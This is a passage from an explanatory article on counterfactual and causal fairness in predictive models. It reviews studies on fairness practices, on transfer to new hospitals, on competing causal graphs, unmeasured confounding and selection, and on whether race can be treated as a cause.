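The model was less fair in the cardiac units with the adjustment than without it. This is probably because the adjustment favoured age groups that were at a disadvantage in the general units but not in the cardiac units, much as the red-car insurer subtracted an effect that had disappeared. Adjusting for demographic parity did not help there either.

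Schrouff and colleagues caution that their tests can reveal problems but cannot prove that a relation is stable, because a small sample may hide a change and the tests compare only averages. They recommend collecting some data from the intended setting early and, before a model influences care, running it there without acting on its predictions.

### Which fairness practices hold up?

Developers often follow general advice on fairness, such as dropping the protected attribute or giving each group its own cutoff. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, tested such advice on datasets that differ slightly in causal structure. They used standard algorithms to infer causal graphs from six real datasets, which left the direction of some arrows undecided. Each way of settling those arrows gave a neighbouring graph, from which they generated new data. They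 then searched for two neighbouring graphs where the same practice had opposite effects on fairness. Their measure of fairness was the gap between groups in the share of people with a favourable outcome whom the model identifies.

For practices that choose inputs, they also changed the overall outcome rate. The table gives the results for logistic regression on four of the datasets. Each cell gives the change in the gap for each of the two neighbours, and a positive figure means the practice made the model less fair.

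| Practice | Census income | COMPAS | Bank marketing | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the protected attribute | +0.24, −0.26 | +0.09, −0.02 | +0.12, −0.06 | +0.16, −0.02 |
| Keep a fixed number of the most predictive covariates | +0.06, −0.27 | +0.08, −0.01 | +0.04, −0.12 | +0.16, −0.06 |
| Keep the most predictive 10% of covariates | +0.40, −0.33 | +0.06, −0.04 | +0.41, −0.28 | +0.26, +0.01 |
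| Keep covariates that pass a significance test | +0.02, −0.01 | +0.08, −0.01 | +0.01, −0.01 | +0.12, −0.01 |

On the other two datasets, about students, no practice changed the gap by more than 0.04.

The significance test held up best, probably because almost every covariate passes it in a large dataset, which leaves the model nearly unchanged. Its effect was largest on the heart data, which come from only 297 patients. Dropping the protected attribute had mixed results, which fits the theory, since adding race made the red-car insurer's predictions fairer.

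Monjezi and colleagues report results for the other practices with the outcome rate unchanged, and most still failed. Setting separate cutoffs for each group gave consistent results in 5 of 15 combinations of dataset and model, and a method that narrows error gaps while preserving calibration gave them in 2. The model settings that mattered most for fairness also differed between neighbouring graphs, so the researchers found no settings that were fair in general. The effects of the input-selection practices varied much less when tested on the original datasets alone, so relying on those tests would have made the advice look more dependable than it is.

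The search looks for the worst pairs, so these results show that failures are possible but not how common they are. Some of the neighbours are hard to believe. One census graph has an arrow from occupation to gender, which Monjezi and colleagues defend as a view about how society perceives gender. The only population shift they tested was a change in the outcome rate, so they did not test a change in A's effect on the covariates.

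### Does fairness carry over to new hospitals?

Many medical studies do not test whether a predictor that is fair in one population stays fair in another. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of models that identify standard views in fetal scans. Only 27 tested a model on data from a new centre, where accuracy fell by a median of 6.4 percentage points. Eleven compared performance across groups of mothers, and five of those found gaps of more than 5 points by body mass index, ethnicity or stage of pregnancy. None had tested a remedy prospectively.

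Retraining a predictor for the new population may not make it fair. *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* examined a model of prolonged opioid use among patients of the US Veterans Health Administration. Retraining improved the model's AUC, but disparities persisted for Hispanic patients, patients who had taken opioids before and patients with severe additional illnesses.

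Synthetic data have given mixed results. *FairGen* (2026) describes a system that generates medical images to balance demographic groups, and tests it on three outside collections of skin, brain and chest images. Accuracy remained competitive with other methods, but the system did better on some fairness measures and worse on others. The paper does not treat these results as evidence about clinical use.

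Differences between groups can also carry over almost unchanged. *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction* tested a model that uses chest scans to find hearts that pump too weakly. At a second hospital, with 8,110 pairs of scans and heart measurements, the model again performed better for men than for women and best among people aged 65 and over. The model's behaviour in a new hospital is therefore predictable, but women there would face the same disadvantage.

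## What if the graph is wrong, or race cannot be treated as a cause?

Both fairness criteria require a causal graph, and usually equations too, any of which may be wrong. It may also make no sense to change a person's race and trace the effects on where they live or how employers treat them, if race consists partly of such social facts. More data could not settle what race consists of, though it could correct a wrong arrow in the graph.

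### Two models that fit the same data

Let X be income in units of $10,000, and let U measure how assertive a person is. In both groups, half the people have U = 3 and half have U = 5. In Model 1, employers reward assertiveness in everyone. In Model 2, they reward it in group 0 and penalize it in group 1.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Income in group 0 | X = U | X = U |
| Income in group 1 | X = U + 1 | X = 9 − U |
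| Incomes recorded in group 0 | $30,000 and $50,000 | $30,000 and $50,000 |
| Incomes recorded in group 1 | $40,000 and $60,000 | $40,000 and $60,000 |
| What a group 0 applicant who earns $50,000 would have earned in group 1 | $60,000 | $40,000 |

The models have the same graph and produce the same records. Even a randomized experiment on A would not distinguish them, as in Silva's example of two potential test scores. Yet the score X − A is counterfactually fair in Model 1 and unfair in Model 2, where the score of the applicant in the last row would fall from 5 to 3.

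Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit any given data, including experimental data. They recommend treating the untestable parts of a model as conjectures and revising them if someone later measures a hidden variable and the results contradict the model. Here, measuring assertiveness would be enough to choose between the two.

Proxy discrimination does not have this problem, because its definition compares whole populations. Two causal models that imply the same result for every experiment must also imply the same distribution of predictions under do(P=p).

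### Fairness under several competing models

An analyst who cannot choose between models might ask for fairness under all of them. In the example, fairness under Model 1 requires equal scores for people who earn $30,000 in group 0 and $40,000 in group 1, and for those who earn $50,000 in group 0 and $60,000 in group 1. Model 2 instead pairs $30,000 with $60,000 and $50,000 with $40,000. To satisfy both, the lender must give everyone the same score. Russell, Kusner and colleagues pointed out in *When Worlds Collide* (2017) that this happens in general, because each new model adds constraints until only constant predictors remain.

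They therefore allow a small amount of unfairness. Under every model on the analyst's list, changing A may change a person's prediction by at most ε. If a model gives only probabilities for the counterfactual, the limit must hold with probability at least 1 − δ. With ε = 0.05, the lender could assign a default risk of 20% to the lower earners in each group and 15% to the higher earners, because no one's prediction would move by more than 5 percentage points under either model.

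To train such a predictor, the analyst minimizes

average loss + λ × (sum over models of the average of max(0, change in prediction − ε)),

and chooses the smallest λ for which the limit holds. In their experiments, Russell and colleagues required it to hold for 95% of people under both models.

"When Worlds Collide" combined the latent-knowledge and residual models of the law-school data, and found that the error rose towards that of a constant predictor as ε shrank. The paper also predicted reoffending in Florida under two graphs that differed in some arrows. Even with a small δ, a linear model and a neural network both clearly beat a constant prediction, and their accuracy approached that of unconstrained models as ε grew.

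Russell and colleagues reject building a fair predictor for each model and averaging the results, because the average may be unfair to a particular person under every model. In the example, both models give U = 5 for the group 0 applicant who earns $50,000, so the average is 5. If Model 1 is true, the applicant would have earned $60,000 in group 1, for which Model 1 gives U = 5 and Model 2 gives U = 3. If Model 2 is true, the applicant would have earned $40,000, for which Model 1 gives U = 3 and Model 2 gives U = 5. Either way, the average would fall to 4.

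An anonymous reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that the method still needs a finite list of known candidate models. The objection is sound, since the guarantee doesn't cover unlisted models. The method is most useful when experts disagree about a few specific arrows in the graph.

Kusner and colleagues also suggest calculating bounds on the influence of hidden variables. Such bounds would not help in the example. Employers might treat any share of people as in Model 1 and the rest as in Model 2, so the applicant's probability of earning $60,000 in group 1 could be anything from 0 to 1.

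### Hidden common causes

The two fairness criteria are vulnerable to different hidden causes. In the lender's model, the postcode is P = A + U_P and income is X = A + P + U_X, so race changes income by 2 in total and the postcode changes it by 1 per unit. The lender estimates the total effect of race from the income gap between groups, and the effect of the postcode from a regression of income on postcode and race.

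Family wealth could be a hidden common cause of race and income. If it adds 1 to the average income of group 1, the gap becomes 3 and the lender subtracts too much for race. Ambition could be a hidden common cause of postcode and income, if ambitious people move closer to jobs and earn more. The regression might then give postcode a coefficient of 1.5 instead of 1.

| Hidden common cause | Score meant to be counterfactually fair | Effect of changing A from 0 to 1 | Score meant to avoid proxy discrimination | Effect of raising P by 1 |
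|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X − 2A | 0 | X − P | 0 |
| Of race and income | X − 3A | −1 | X − P | 0 |
| Of postcode and income | X − 2A | 0 | X − 1.5P | −0.5 |

In *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) develop a way to measure such errors. They keep the graph fixed but let the background variables of different covariates be correlated, as they would be if the covariates had a hidden common cause.

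1. Fit the equations as if there were no hidden causes, and train a predictor on the residuals.
2. Choose a correlation between the background variables and fit the equations again.
3. Use the new equations to calculate each person's counterfactual covariates.
4. Apply the original predictor to the actual and counterfactual covariates, and average the squared differences between its predictions.

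With more than two covariates, an algorithm searches within a chosen limit for the correlations that produce the most unfairness. The analyst cannot learn the true correlations from the data, but can find how strong they would have to be to cause unacceptable unfairness and ask experts whether correlations that strong are plausible.

On the law-school data, unfairness jumped at small correlations, rose only gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and increased again near 1. The researchers suspect that a slightly wrong model caused the jump and that numerical instability caused the final rise. They found a similar pattern when they used a 2014 survey of UK National Health Service staff to predict health from satisfaction with the job, managers and organisation, with race as the protected attribute.

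The curves may be fairly flat because, in a linear model, a hidden common cause of two covariates leaves the estimate of race's total effect unchanged (last row of the table). The study assumes for simplicity that nothing in the model affects race (A), so it does not test hidden common causes of race and a covariate, which are the more serious threat to counterfactual fairness.

In both datasets, the predictor stayed less unfair than two ordinary predictors, one with race as an input and one without. But the researchers scored the ordinary predictors by their distance from the fair one, not by how much their predictions changed with race. The comparison is weak evidence because a predictor that added the same constant to every fair score would count as unfair on that measure.

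### People missing from the records

Selection can create the more serious kind of association, between A and the background variables. Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) examine it in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*. Most models in this field assume that the background variables are independent of A. For law school applicants, this implies that if the men who applied had been born female, they would on average have had the same grades and test scores as the women who applied. In the 1950s, however, most male students would probably not have gone to college at all if they had been born female.

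The assumption can also produce predictions that seem plainly unfair. Suppose a disability halves the time a person can study. Someone who reaches the applicant pool despite it is probably exceptional, and without the disability would have stood out among all applicants. But a standard model would treat an average applicant with the disability as equivalent to an average applicant without it.

Fawkes and colleagues, who treat sex at birth as random in the whole population, show that the Adult census data contradict the assumption. The dataset includes only people who meet conditions such as working some hours and earning more than $100 a year, and women are 0.475 times as likely as men to appear in it. A woman who meets the conditions is certain to be included. For a standard model to be right, her probability of inclusion if she had been born male would have to be 1/0.475, or about 2.1,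 which is impossible.

No such model can give correct counterfactuals for these data. The path-specific results that Chiappa and Gillam obtained from the data therefore depend on an assumption that does not hold. A predictor that is fair according to such a model is guaranteed only to satisfy demographic parity among the people in the records.

### Uncertainty about the arrows

Ten variables can be connected in about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs, so an analyst is unlikely to be sure of every arrow. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2025) proposes auditing a model under many graphs. The analyst states only what is known, for example that nothing affects race. An algorithm then infers graphs from random resamples of the data, keeping every graph that fits equally well. For each graph, the analyst fits equations, calculates everyone's counterfactual,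 and counts how many of the model's decisions change. The variation between graphs gives an interval for that count.

The first test of the method used simulated data with two covariates, X₁ and X₂. The table shows how often logistic regression's negative predictions for group 0 would have been positive in group 1.

| What the analyst assumes | Predictions that change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
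| Nothing | 20.5% | 0% to 60.0% |
| Neither covariate affects A | 57.9% | 50.0% to 66.7% |
| A does not directly affect X₁ | 0.4% | 0% to 6.7% |
| A does not directly affect X₂ | 18.4% | 0% to 59.2% |

The second and third intervals do not overlap, although they come from the same data and classifier, so at least one of them is wrong. A narrow interval means that the graphs agree once the analyst has made an assumption, but it is not evidence for that assumption.

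On the COMPAS data, the researchers assumed that race, age and sex have no causes among the recorded variables. They trained three classifiers to predict reoffending without using race. Of the Black defendants predicted to reoffend, between 28% and 39% would have received the opposite prediction if they had been white. The intervals for these percentages were at most about 4 points wide. On the Adult data, similar assumptions changed an uncertain finding of no discrimination to a confident finding of discrimination against women.

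These intervals leave out several kinds of error. The method assumes no hidden variables, and the algorithm that infers the graphs assumes no selection. Fawkes and colleagues found that selection was a problem in the Adult data. Valério and colleagues also use linear equations with additive errors for every graph. In the assertiveness example, Models 1 and 2 share a graph, so this kind of audit would treat the applicant's counterfactual income as certain even though it could be $40,000 or $60,000.

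### What robustness methods lose

Robustness methods rely on the same arrows. In the earlier hospital example, a shadow appears on the scans of 80% of patients with a disease, whatever their group. Suppose instead that it appears for 90% of men with the disease and 50% of women with it, but the hospital has overlooked the arrow from sex to the shadow. A classifier that looks only for the shadow is then unfair, because some women with the disease would have had a shadow if they had been men. It is also not robust, because the share of cases it misses rises from 18% to 42% if women's share of the patients with the disease rises from 20% to 80%.

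The hospital has a good chance of finding this mistake. The gap between 90% and 50% in its own records violates equalized odds, and it should notice a rise in missed cases as diagnoses are confirmed.

Robustness methods also need fewer assumptions, because the stability rule uses the graph but not the equations. If default depends only on income, a lender that predicts from income does not have to choose between Models 1 and 2. Its predictions are equally accurate under both, so nobody can tell from repayment records which counterfactual was right.

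### Can race be separated from its effects?

Some critics think racial counterfactuals have a more basic problem than an incorrect arrow in the causal graph. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, report that the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2018 that the counterfactual causal model is the wrong tool for detecting discrimination in both law and social science. They add that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann suggested in 2020 that diagrams of what constitutes a social category might work better than diagrams of what it causes.

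In chess, for example, moving diagonally is part of what makes a piece a bishop, not an effect of being one, so nobody could turn a bishop into a rook and then observe how the change affected its moves.

A causal graph treats race and postcode as separate things, so an analyst can change race and work out how postcode would change. But many social scientists hold that race is a social reality tied to a history of unequal resources and opportunities. If living in segregated housing is part of what it means to belong to a racial group, the arrow from race to postcode does not connect a cause to a separate effect. Changing race while leaving every other equation alone then has no clear meaning.

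The disagreement affects the counterfactual values. Suppose group 1 earns $10,000 more on average, half because employers favour it and half because its families have more wealth to spend on education. A group 0 applicant who earns $40,000 would have earned $45,000 in group 1 if family wealth is a background variable, but $50,000 if unequal wealth is part of what race is. We cannot tell from the records which is right. A lender could require approximate fairness under both assumptions by using the method of Russell and colleagues, which they also intend for political disputes about what a model should include.

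Kusner and colleagues suggested treating the mother's race as a protected attribute, along with the child's. Fawkes and colleagues reply that this only moves the problem back a generation, because the mother's race is associated with the same inequalities in her own childhood.

Kasirzadeh and Smart conclude that most social categories may not allow the manipulation that counterfactuals require. Under counterfactual fairness, income, postcode and all other descendants of race can change when race is changed, so part of their criticism is mistaken in assuming that everything else about the person stays the same. Their main point still holds, because the analyst has to decide which characteristics belong to race and which belong to the fixed background.

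### Replacing race with specific changes

Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat an intervention on race at a particular time as shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which may be possible even if nobody could carry them all out together. For example, an experiment that randomizes the names on job applications intervenes on the perception of race.

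This gives racial counterfactuals a meaning, but not a single one. A lender could have any of these changes in mind:

| What changes | What responds |
|---|---|
| The name on the loan application | Only a score that uses the name |
| How employers have perceived the applicant since the start of working life | Income |
| How employers and landlords have perceived the applicant since then | Income and postcode |
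| The family into which the applicant was born | Schooling, wealth, income and postcode |

Fawkes and colleagues show that counterfactual fairness depends on when the hypothetical change in sex happens. If sex changed only at the moment of application to law school, grades and test scores would stay the same because they came earlier, so a model that left sex out would be counterfactually fair. Counterfactual fairness is stricter than unawareness only if the change happens earlier. But an earlier change alters more of the person's life, which makes it less certain that the person would have applied at all.

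The reply works better for sex than for race. Chance largely determines a child's sex, so we can imagine the same parents, in the same house, having a daughter instead of a son. A child's race, however, is tied to the parents' circumstances. Fawkes and colleagues leave race out of their formal analysis for this reason, though they note that the constructivist criticism also applies to gender.

### Changing a proxy instead

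Kilbertus and colleagues (2017) avoid the question of whether race can be treated as a cause by intervening on proxies. Discrimination often works through signs of group membership, such as names. Kilbertus (2021) observes in the thesis *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* that accounts of real cases tend to describe group membership as "perceived" or "seemingly" held. In one randomized study in India, teachers gave lower marks to exams that seemed to be the work of lower-caste children.

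Kasirzadeh and Smart say that their criticism also applies to the 2017 paper. It does apply to the procedure for removing unresolved discrimination, which requires a score to have the same distribution under do(A=0) and do(A=1). It is weaker against the test for proxy discrimination, where the lender uses recorded race only to compare applicants of the same race when estimating the proxy's effect. That comparison doesn't require race to be something anyone could change.

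Interventions on other proxies are harder to define than interventions on names. Changing someone's postcode could mean moving an adult next month or having a child grow up somewhere else, and these would affect income differently. The approach is also narrower, since a score such as X − P still passes on an employer's racial pay gap.

### Doing without counterfactuals

Makar and D'Amour chose risk invariance (equal expected loss in every population), which they say avoids the "conceptual ambiguity" of counterfactuals about protected attributes. They cite Kohler-Hausmann's work when explaining this choice.

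Their account still makes some causal claims about sex. Their graph has an arrow from sex to the X-ray image, and they explain the lack of a causal link between sex and pneumonia by saying that intervening on one would not change the other. But the proof that equalized odds gives risk invariance doesn't depend on these claims. It assumes only that images of patients with the same sex and diagnosis have the same distribution in every population, and that the overall rate of disease stays the same. Both conditions are statistical, so sex can be treated as just a label in the records.

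Risk invariance avoids the conceptual objection most completely, but it does not answer the original question because it concerns how often a predictor is wrong. A lender could satisfy it with a score based on income and still be unable to tell an applicant whether the score would have been higher if employers had not discriminated.
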